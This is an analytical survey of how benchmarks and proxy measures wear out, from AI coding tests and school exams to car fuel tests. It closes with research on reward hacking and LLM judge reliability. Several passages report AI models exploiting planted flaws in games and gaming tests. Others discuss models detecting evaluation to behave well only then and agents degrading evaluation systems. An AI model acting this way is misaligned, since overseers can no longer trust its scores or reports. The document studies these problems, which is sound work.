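LiveCodeBench, which supplies some of LiveBench's programming problems, collects problems from coding contests and records their release dates. An evaluator can then avoid leaked problems by using only those newer than a model's training data, but new contest problems are not necessarily harder than old ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench among its "legacy" evaluations, alongside fixed tests such as MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. A likely reason is that the best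 models solve too many of the problems for their scores to distinguish them.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tests base models without questions, by measuring how well they predict newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. If a model gives the next token a probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits, so a probability of a half takes one bit and an eighth takes three. The compression rate is the total for a document divided by its original size, and lower is better. On 7,000 texts from July 2026, a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters averaged 6.0%, and a Falcon model with half a billion averaged 9.9%.

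This method needs no answer key or judge, but it can't assess how well a model follows instructions, which models mostly learn after this first stage of training. Across 80 models, those that compressed technical text better did tend to score higher on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of knowledge (the rank correlation was −0.88, negative because a lower compression rate is better). Tan and colleagues acknowledge that later models may train on the July texts, so they have to keep collecting new ones. A model's rate could also change from month to month because the new texts are easier to predict, so a fair comparison requires running all the models on the same texts.

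Language models can also write the replacement questions. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), one model reads a textbook chapter, works out a chain of reasoning and writes a question to fit it, and a second model checks the result. Experts examined a random tenth of the questions and found wrong answers in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance questions. They needed about 24 minutes per question, so expert checking is still slow even though models do the writing. A new set from the same textbooks would prevent models from relying on memorized answers, but it would still test only textbook knowledge.

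### Dynabench and adversarial collection

A test can stay difficult if people write its items to defeat current models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, introduced a web platform for collecting such items:

1. A person writes an example that the current model should get wrong, such as a misleading question about a passage.
2. The model responds immediately, so the person can learn its weaknesses and try again.
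3. Other people check that the example has a clear right answer.
4. The organizers add the verified examples to the data, train a new model and start another round.

The platform was a response to tests that had worn out quickly. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, had saturated within a year, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Kiela and colleagues built on an earlier three-round project in which people wrote statements and models judged whether they followed from a passage. Models that scored over 90% on two older tests of this skill scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds.

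Such low scores are partly due to how the questions were selected. Suppose models A and B each get 95% of ordinary questions right and make their mistakes independently. On a test made only of A's mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 95%, although the two are equally good. An adversarial test can therefore reveal weaknesses without measuring how often they matter in ordinary use, and it disadvantages the model that people attacked. Kiela and colleagues reduced this bias in their fourth round by having people attack two models with different designs at once.

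Finding errors also gets harder as models improve. In the later rounds of the earlier project, fewer than one in ten attempts by online workers produced a verified error.

### Twenty rounds of adversarial data

Examples that expose a model's mistakes are also useful for training. Most projects had collected them for only one to three rounds, so Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They used the same kind of task as the three-round project but only ten passages, so that each round could make a noticeable difference. Online workers wrote 550 statements per round under each of three conditions: with no model to fool, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round. After other workers checked the labels, each condition had about 7,000 to 7,700 usable statements.

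Researchers wrote about 1,000 statements for the final test without trying to fool any model. During the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the highest accuracy. By round 20, training on statements written to fool the retrained model worked best, giving 84.4% accuracy. That was 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary statements, which implies that ordinary statements gave about 79% accuracy. People scored 93.2% on the same test.

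The adversarial statements were more varied and contained fewer accidental clues. A model shown only the statement, without the passage, could guess the right label for 75% of ordinary statements and 70% of adversarial ones. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off.

When Wallace and colleagues trained a different language model on the same data, it made only 16% fewer errors with the adversarial statements than with ordinary ones (85.8% accuracy against 83.1%), so part of the benefit seems specific to the model that the workers had attacked. On two outside test sets, none of the three kinds of data improved on the starting model, so the extra variety helped only with new statements about the same ten passages.

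### Why progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether repeated rounds of model training and data collection must keep producing better models. In their idealized version, developers can always train a classifier that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the current data. Annotators then find all of its errors, and the organizers mix these in equal parts with the original data and the errors from earlier rounds. The final prediction is a majority vote of the classifiers.

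Let ε be 1%, and suppose the original data represent the cases that matter. The first classifier's errors make up half of the second dataset. The second classifier gets at most 1% of that dataset wrong, so it repeats at most 2% of the first one's errors, or 0.02% of all original cases. Its own error rate on the original data is at most 2%. The third classifier repeats at most 3% of each predecessor's errors, or 0.03% and 0.06% of the original cases. A majority vote fails only where at least two of the three classifiers fail, so it errs on at most the sum of these overlaps, 0.11% of cases. In general, the limit is 11ε². Shirali and colleagues prove a result of this form, with an error of order ε² after three rounds.

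Further rounds don't guarantee further progress, because a new classifier can repeat old errors. After 100 rounds, the errors from any one early round make up only about 1% of the data, so a classifier that is allowed a 1% error rate can get all of them wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however the organizers weight the data and the votes, the combined error in some cases never falls below ε²/8. For ε = 1%, this floor is one error in 80,000 examples, compared with about one in 900 for the three-round guarantee. More rounds might still reduce the error within that range.

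They also simulated the process on two existing datasets, one of images and one of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so a perfect solution existed. The combined error still levelled off above zero, and runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

A more complex design does better. The organizers run three rounds and treat the resulting majority vote as a single classifier. They collect its errors, run three more rounds on the new mixture, and repeat both steps once. After nine rounds, a vote over the three combined classifiers has an error of order ε³. For ε = 1%, ignoring constants, that is one in a million instead of one in 10,000. The groups of rounds have to run in sequence, because annotators working separately might find the same weaknesses. Another layer would take 27 rounds, more than any study known to Shirali and colleagues had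 attempted.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 2% of the original examples have random labels and a classifier gets all the others right. All its apparent errors then come from the randomly labelled examples, so a search for hard cases selects only those. After one round of mixing the selected examples with the original data in equal parts, 51% of the data has random labels.

The theory and the 20-round experiment are compatible. Shirali and colleagues describe the worst case and assume unlimited data in every round. Wallace and colleagues added only 550 statements per round, so later rounds also helped by adding data, and their careful label checks would have limited the build-up of noise.

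### How two coding benchmarks wore out

SWE-bench Verified had a useful life of about 18 months. In this benchmark, models repair faults in open-source software, and hidden tests check the repairs. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 problems that engineers had selected from 1,699 to exclude unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data.

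OpenAI examined 138 of the remaining problems, which one of its models couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. A model that failed all of these roughly 82 faulty problems would score at most about 84%. Close to that limit, models benefit from remembering solutions or related details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. The faulty problems mattered little while models were failing most of the sound ones.

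OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same switch for its own dashboard, noting that the new test covers four programming languages while the old one covers only Python. The replacement wore out faster than the old test, with the best models' scores rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit also led OpenAI to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

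If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs and others rejected correct ones, so the score could be too high or too low. Harder tasks had put off saturation for a few months but had not fixed the problem of faulty tests.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 language benchmarks. In the paper, a benchmark is saturated when its top models are close to the highest level anyone has reached and chance could explain the differences between them. The saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's estimated standard error. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

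That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep huge tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 1,000 questions. The index is then 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.13, which counts as low. When they tried this alternative, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding how many have worn out.

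Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated. Hidden test sets gave no clear protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, and secrecy isn't meant to stop models from genuinely mastering a task. Akhtar and colleagues advise organizers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. They add that saturation of a sound test can be good news, since the models may have learned the skill.

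### Comparing scores across a revision

Every revision makes it harder to tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test. In October 2026, Moonshot's model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in fourth place. It lost that place within about a week because the index had changed, as Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index nine months after the previous one. It dropped three tests, added two and revised three others, partly by removing questions that had become public or too easy. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. The revision widened the gap between the leading model and Kimi, the best model with open or soon-to-be-open weights, from 3 points to 12. The gap may have widened because Kimi had adapted to public questions, or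 because the new mix of tasks suits it less. The overall score isn't enough to tell which.

Alongside the new version of its index, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. The company can then revise the first index so that it stays informative about current models, without losing the trend.

A common way to link two versions of a test is to give both to the same models. Suppose model A scores 80 on the old version and 40 on the new one, and model B scores 90 and 60. If the relationship is linear, each point on the old version is worth two on the new one, and a later model that scores 70 on the new version would score 95 on the old. But if leaked questions had raised B's old score from 85 to 90, the correct figure would be 87.5. Inflation in the old scores used for the link therefore distorts later comparisons between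 the versions.

### Test scores in US schools

American school districts have repeated this cycle for decades. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large urban district that replaced its standardized test in 1987. Third-graders' average mathematics score immediately fell by about half a school year, but by 1990 it had returned to its level on the old test.

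The drop could have meant only that the new test was harder, so the researchers gave the old test to a sample of third-graders in 1990. These pupils scored about half a school year below those who had taken it in 1986, when it still counted. Schools had shifted their preparation from the old test to the new one, so the recovery was not evidence that pupils knew more mathematics. Pupils scored about half a school year higher on whichever test counted.

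*Assessments and Accountability* (Linn, 2000) describes the same sawtooth in state results, where scores fall when a state introduces a new test and then rise for several years. Replacing the test removed the inflation only temporarily, because the new test was of the same general type and carried the same consequences.

Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for low-stakes tests, so these tests show how much of a rise in scores on an official test is real. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's test with a national one that has no consequences for schools. Gains were several times larger on the state test, and the gap between white and minority pupils narrowed on that test but not on the national one.

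In the mid-1990s, Chicago began to hold schools and pupils accountable for test results. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Jacob found that scores on the test used for accountability rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state test. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies. The two tests differ somewhat in content, but that alone is unlikely to explain why scores on one kept rising much faster than on the other after the stakes went up.

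### Fuel use in European cars

European regulators changed both the details of their official fuel consumption test and what it measured. The test is done in a laboratory, and taxes and emission limits depend on the result. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, compared official figures with drivers' records and other road data in its *From Laboratory to Road* series. New cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017, so a car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres in 2017 used about 7.

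The old test involved gentle driving and left manufacturers plenty of freedom, for example in how they prepared the car. Official carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, the proxy, fell by about 30% over the period. Actual emissions, the true target, fell by only about 10% after allowing for the wider gap between the two.

From 2017 the European Union phased in a longer and faster test with stricter rules. The council's later study of German drivers' records found that the gap was about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. Part of this increase may be an artefact of the transition. Regulators based later emission targets on 2020 results from the new test, so manufacturers had a reason to avoid very low results at first.

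Since 2021 new cars have had to record their own fuel use, which gives regulators a measure much closer to the goal. European Commission data from these meters, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than in the test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times the official figure, because drivers used the electric motor much less than the test assumed. A faster or longer laboratory test would not have revealed this mistaken assumption.

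### How fast measures decay

| Measure | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| District mathematics test | Regained a drop of half a school year | 3 years |
| Old European car test | Gap to road use grew from 8% to 39% | 16 years |
| New European car test | Gap grew from 8% to 14% | 4 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | From release to OpenAI's withdrawal | 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Best score rose from 23% to 80% | 8 months |

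The gap for European cars grew by about 1.9 percentage points a year under the old test and 1.5 under the new one. The new test removed most of the accumulated gap but slowed its growth only a little, if at all.

The coding benchmarks wore out much faster, but their scores don't separate real improvement from inflation. The school and car studies could do so because they compared each proxy with a second measure. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro combines better programming with whatever models gained from faulty tests and familiar tasks, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. A test can also become useless because models have mastered it, even if its scores never diverged from real ability.

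Part of the difference in speed comes from how often people can respond to a measure. A school prepares one group of pupils a year, so the district's scores recovered in about three attempts. Manufacturers typically sell a car model for six or seven years before replacing it, so 16 years covers only two or three generations. They can, however, adjust an existing model or its test preparation sooner. AI companies release several models a year and can test many versions of each beforehand.

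## Whether better measurement can keep up with stronger optimization

Recent coding benchmarks wore out quickly, and AI models are still improving. A sceptic can argue that no remedy will hold against optimizers that keep getting stronger:

1. Any finite set of measures leaves some bad behaviour unpenalized.
2. A stronger optimizer is more likely to find that behaviour.
3. The remedies weaken as optimizers improve, because ensemble members make the same mistakes, secret tests become guessable and revisions arrive late.

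If all three premises are true, better measurement can only delay divergence. The first premise is close to a theorem, but the evidence for the third is mixed.

### Behaviour that no measure penalizes

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher on it than another but is worth less. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. This can't happen if the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another is then worth at least as much.

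That changes once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 but scores 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may include chance, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does and those that give every policy the same score.

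Suppose policies can mix other policies at random, and the proxy and the true goal agree on the best and the worst policy. Suppose also that a third policy has the same true value as a mix with 60% of the best policy and 40% of the worst, but the same proxy score as a 70% mix. A 65% mix then has a lower proxy score than the third policy but a higher true value. Such reversals are impossible only if each policy's true value and proxy score match those of the same mix, which makes the two rankings identical. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy score doesn't prevent reversals. If the list of possible policies is finite, however, there is always a proxy that leaves out some distinctions but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

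*Nearest unblocked strategy*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes how this could happen. Suppose developers tell an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and the AI's next-best plan is a different drug with much the same effect. Yudkowsky expects this to recur when the AI searches for whatever satisfies its goal, when there are too many options for anyone to list every plan similar to a bad one, and when the goal doesn't capture everything people value. In noughts and crosses, one can check every square, so a ban on the centre works. Yudkowsky advises allowing only approved kinds of action instead of banning bad ones one by one.

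In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) build on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to prove that an AI agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluators leave out. For agents that use tools, they then assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools add another. If each tool adds exactly one and a fifth of the pairs add another, 10 tools give 19 qualities and 100 tools give 1,090. A developer who builds two checks per tool can cover all the qualities with 10 tools, but only 18% of them with 100.

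These results arguably prove less than they seem to. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because it counts reversals that no optimizer would come across. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would undervalue doing so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, in which hacking means ending up with a lower true reward than the starting policy had. A repaired proxy can be safe by that standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves such a guarantee for its own repair method. Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal one, so their first result doesn't show that optimizing a proxy is worse than doing nothing. Their count also assumes that every quality needs its own check, but one test of a finished program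 can cover many interactions.

A second reply is that a system may learn what a series of patches has in common. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. A robot that treats these bans as examples could infer that it shouldn't break vases. The post leaves open whether this would work for more important rules, or whether the system would learn to manipulate the person who writes them.

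### What lies at the top of the ranking

For best-of-n, the second premise depends on how good the proxy's highest-scoring answers really are. Suppose true quality rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the proxy's ranking, except that a small share of answers at the top are worthless. The table shows the average true quality of the answer that best-of-n picks.

| Worthless share | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
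|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Making the flaw 100 times rarer moves the peak from about n = 10 to about n = 100 and delays the collapse by a factor of 100.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out when a decline in the true score is inevitable. As n grows, the winner comes from an ever-smaller group at the top of the ranking. Enough selection must eventually lower the true score if true quality falls toward the top of the ranking, but heavy selection eventually helps if quality rises there.

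They also state that the true score can change direction at most once as n grows, but this isn't true of every proxy. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true score is 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50 and recovers to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The claim holds if true quality rises along the ranking and then falls once, as in the table.

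The sceptic therefore needs to show that true quality usually falls at the highest proxy scores, but whether it does varies from proxy to proxy. In tests of pessimistic selection on school mathematics, heavy best-of-n selection made results worse with the weakest reward model but not with the strongest.

Early experiments with reinforcement learning also gave mixed results. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated settings, varying the agents' capability mainly through model size. As capability increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys but the proxy was average speed. Smaller models let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This kept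 the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

A developer who extrapolated from the smaller models would have missed that change. But the other four proxies caused no such fall. In an aeroplane game, the proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, while the true goal was the game's ordinary score. More capable agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

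For current language models, the tendency to exploit a flaw matters as well as the ability to find it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted flaws in 21 text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code, and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. Averaged over four kinds of flaw, GPT-5.4 exploited them in 8.5% of runs, GPT-5-Codex in 23.3% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 28.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won without cheating more often than any other model and had one of the lowest exploitation rates, at 9.5%. In SpecBench, stronger coding agents also had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

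However, the same models cheated more when Roth and colleagues made the games harder, and telling them not to cheat made them cheat less often but did not stop them. Better training may therefore reduce cheating on a given task while users keep giving models harder tasks, on which they are more likely to cheat.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Ensembles help only when their members make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards with 71 and 349 models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more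 often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

These comparisons with chance overstate the problem somewhat, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A few pairs of models may also have undisclosed connections. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

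*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracy. Among 130 models, similarity still increased with accuracy, even between models from different developers, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

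Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with reference labels.

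| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges come from three companies, yet by the usual formula they are worth only 1.4 independent ones.

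A higher correlation doesn't mean more shared mistakes, though. If two judges each err with probability m and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability m² + ρ·m(1 − m). That gives about 5% for a pair of the strongest judges and 16% for a pair of the small ones, so an optimizer has fewer answers that fool both judges to find when the judges are strong. But the table of worthless answers shows that a thorough search can find flaws far rarer than one in twenty.

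Wrong labels can also make judges appear to share errors. Suppose the judges' real mistakes are independent but 5% of the reference labels are wrong. Every judge that answers correctly on those pairs is then counted as mistaken. This alone would produce an error correlation of 0.56 for judges with a measured accuracy of 92%, but only 0.03 for judges at 66%. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for the weaker judges, as this calculation predicts. Wrong labels could still matter a great deal for the stronger judges.

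On safety questions, the same three leading models had an accuracy of 71% and a correlation of 0.60. Mislabelling is a less plausible explanation here, because about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong. The models more likely share a view of what is safe that differs from the labellers'. If the labels express what people want, this is a serious shared error.

Adding weak judges to strong ones makes a panel more independent but not necessarily better. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and slightly improved the majority vote. But the three strongest models alone still did best, except on the safety questions, where the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three scored 68.0%.

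Another partial remedy is to test the models on related questions. If two models' outputs both rank A as heavier than B, B heavier than C, and C heavier than A, the models share at least one error, whatever the true weights are. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses these shared contradictions to calculate a minimum for the shared error without labels. The method misses errors that the models make consistently, because those errors produce no contradictions, and the impossibility result of Afrin and Shihab still applies to them.

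### Secret tests and late revisions

The other two parts of the third premise have less systematic evidence. One recent model showed signs of having information about rules found only in a benchmark's hidden tests. Some of these signs may reflect good guesses, and a guessed rule does no harm if it is part of the real task. A model that could detect when it was being evaluated would be a bigger problem, because it could behave well only during evaluations, and fresh questions wouldn't reveal this. Evaluators would have to make tests resemble ordinary use or check a random sample of ordinary use.

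Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some capability threshold will stop gaming the evaluation and start degrading the evaluation system itself. They partially analyze this threshold but do not prove the conjecture.

Revisions can arrive late because nobody knows in advance when a policy will start to exploit a flaw. But automatic monitors can respond faster than people, so whether revisions are too slow depends on how fast the proxy is revised compared with how fast the policy learns to exploit it.

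### The case for keeping up

Optimists think developers can keep optimization pressure within the range where their measurements remain reliable, but few researchers claim that a proxy can withstand unlimited optimization.

Stronger models can improve graders as well as optimizers, which is one reason for optimism. Replacing a weak grader with a strong one greatly reduced exploitation in the rubric experiments. A grader may not have to be better than the system it trains. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from small models specialized for each task. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1% across 15 language tasks, 4.1 points below the small models, and overtook them by improving 7.4 points. The gains were larger when teacher and student made different mistakes, so this advantage would shrink as models became more similar.

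Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks that are easier to check than to do. Medical advice is only partly like this, since a grader can look up a stated dose but may not notice a missing warning.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues believe that developers could prevent some reward model errors by recording how strongly people prefer an answer, as well as which answer they prefer, though they have not tested this. Without that information, a reward model can predict every choice correctly and still exaggerate a small difference in quality.

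Pessimism gives up some improvements to stay close to familiar behaviour, but it doesn't require anyone to predict the next flaw in the proxy. Skalse and colleagues reach a related conclusion because they consider learned reward functions almost certainly hackable. They recommend restricting the possible policies, limiting optimization, or not relying on it.

Delaying the point where the proxy and the true reward diverge is enough if optimization stops before reaching it. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate where stronger selection stops helping. It can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which picks each of the n answers with a probability that rises with its score instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. In one test with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, the proxy was wrong only for the top 5%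 of answers. From about n = 50, the tuned method achieved 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

The procedure needs true scores for the answers that optimization selects. If the worthless answers make up 0.01% of the total, checking 1,000 random answers will probably miss them all. But the proxy ranks them first, so drawing 50,000 answers and checking the ten with the highest proxy scores will almost certainly find some. This works for best-of-n because the answers come from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning produces new kinds of answers, so the developer has to keep checking, and the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw could occur between two checks.

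### A race between finding and repairing flaws

A simple model shows how the two sides' speeds combine. Suppose an optimizer finds f new flaws in a proxy each month and developers take T months on average to repair one. If both numbers are steady,

open flaws = f × T.

This is Little's law from the study of queues, and it holds approximately if f and T change slowly. With six new flaws a month and a repair time of two months, 12 flaws are open at any moment. The table shows four ways this could develop.

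| Case | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws halve each year, repair time stays the same | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| New flaws double each year, repair time halves | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| New flaws double each year, repair time stays the same | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Both stay the same, but from now on one new flaw in ten goes unnoticed | 12 | 18 | 25 |

In the first case, measurement improves faster than optimization, which could happen if each repair also closed many related loopholes, as when a robot learns not to break any vase. In the second case, better graders exactly offset better optimizers. In the third, optimization improves faster, for example because people have to investigate every flaw and can't work any faster.

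In the last case, neither side speeds up, but developers never repair the flaws they don't notice, so these accumulate. After two years, nobody knows about more than half of the open flaws. These unnoticed flaws include errors that all graders share, so adding more of the same graders wouldn't help.

Repairs can also create flaws. If each repair creates c new flaws on average, and those need repairs too, six original flaws a month become a total of 6 / (1 − c) a month. At c = 0.5 that is 12 a month, which doubles the number of open flaws. At c = 1 or more, the number of open flaws keeps growing.

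A comment on the post about learning patches quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat describing such a case. In the early 1980s, his program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. It found a powerful tactic in which damaged warships swapped places with undamaged ones held in reserve as fuel tenders, and the organizers changed the rules to weaken the tactic. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new trick was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet down.

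In the model, all flaws are equally harmful. If a single flaw could cause irreversible damage, the average number of open flaws would matter less than whether developers found that one before anyone used the system.

### Observations that would tell the outcomes apart

Benchmark scores don't show which case applies, because they rise both when models improve and when models exploit flaws. Tests with planted flaws are more informative. Developers could repeat those of Roth and colleagues with each new model, keeping some tasks the same and making others harder. If models exploited the flaws less often on both sets of tasks, that would point towards the first case, but a drop only on the old tasks would leave the question open. Since the designers know every planted flaw, these tests measure how willing and able models are to use a loophole, but not how many loopholes real proxies contain.

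For real flaws, developers could record when exploitation began, when someone noticed it, when a repair took effect and whether a similar exploit appeared afterward. If repairs get faster but similar exploits keep appearing, Yudkowsky's account fits better than the vase example.

The number of unnoticed flaws is the hardest to estimate, but two independent audits can give a rough figure. Suppose each audit finds 20 flaws, and 10 of these are found by both. The second audit found half of the flaws that the first did, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 40. Together the audits found 30, leaving about 10 unknown. If both audits tend to miss the same flaws, the estimate will be too low, so they should use different methods and evidence, such as human inspection for one and tests of the finished work for the other.

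The key figure for a panel of graders is how often all of them accept the same bad answer, measured on cases with carefully verified labels. This rate could fall even while the graders' errors become more correlated. Researchers should also measure it on answers that the latest policies produce under strong optimization, because a panel that rarely fails on ordinary answers may fail often on those.

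Gold-model experiments could test the whole process by strengthening the policy and the proxy together over several generations. Measurement is keeping up if the optimization pressure at which the true score peaks grows faster than the pressure developers apply.
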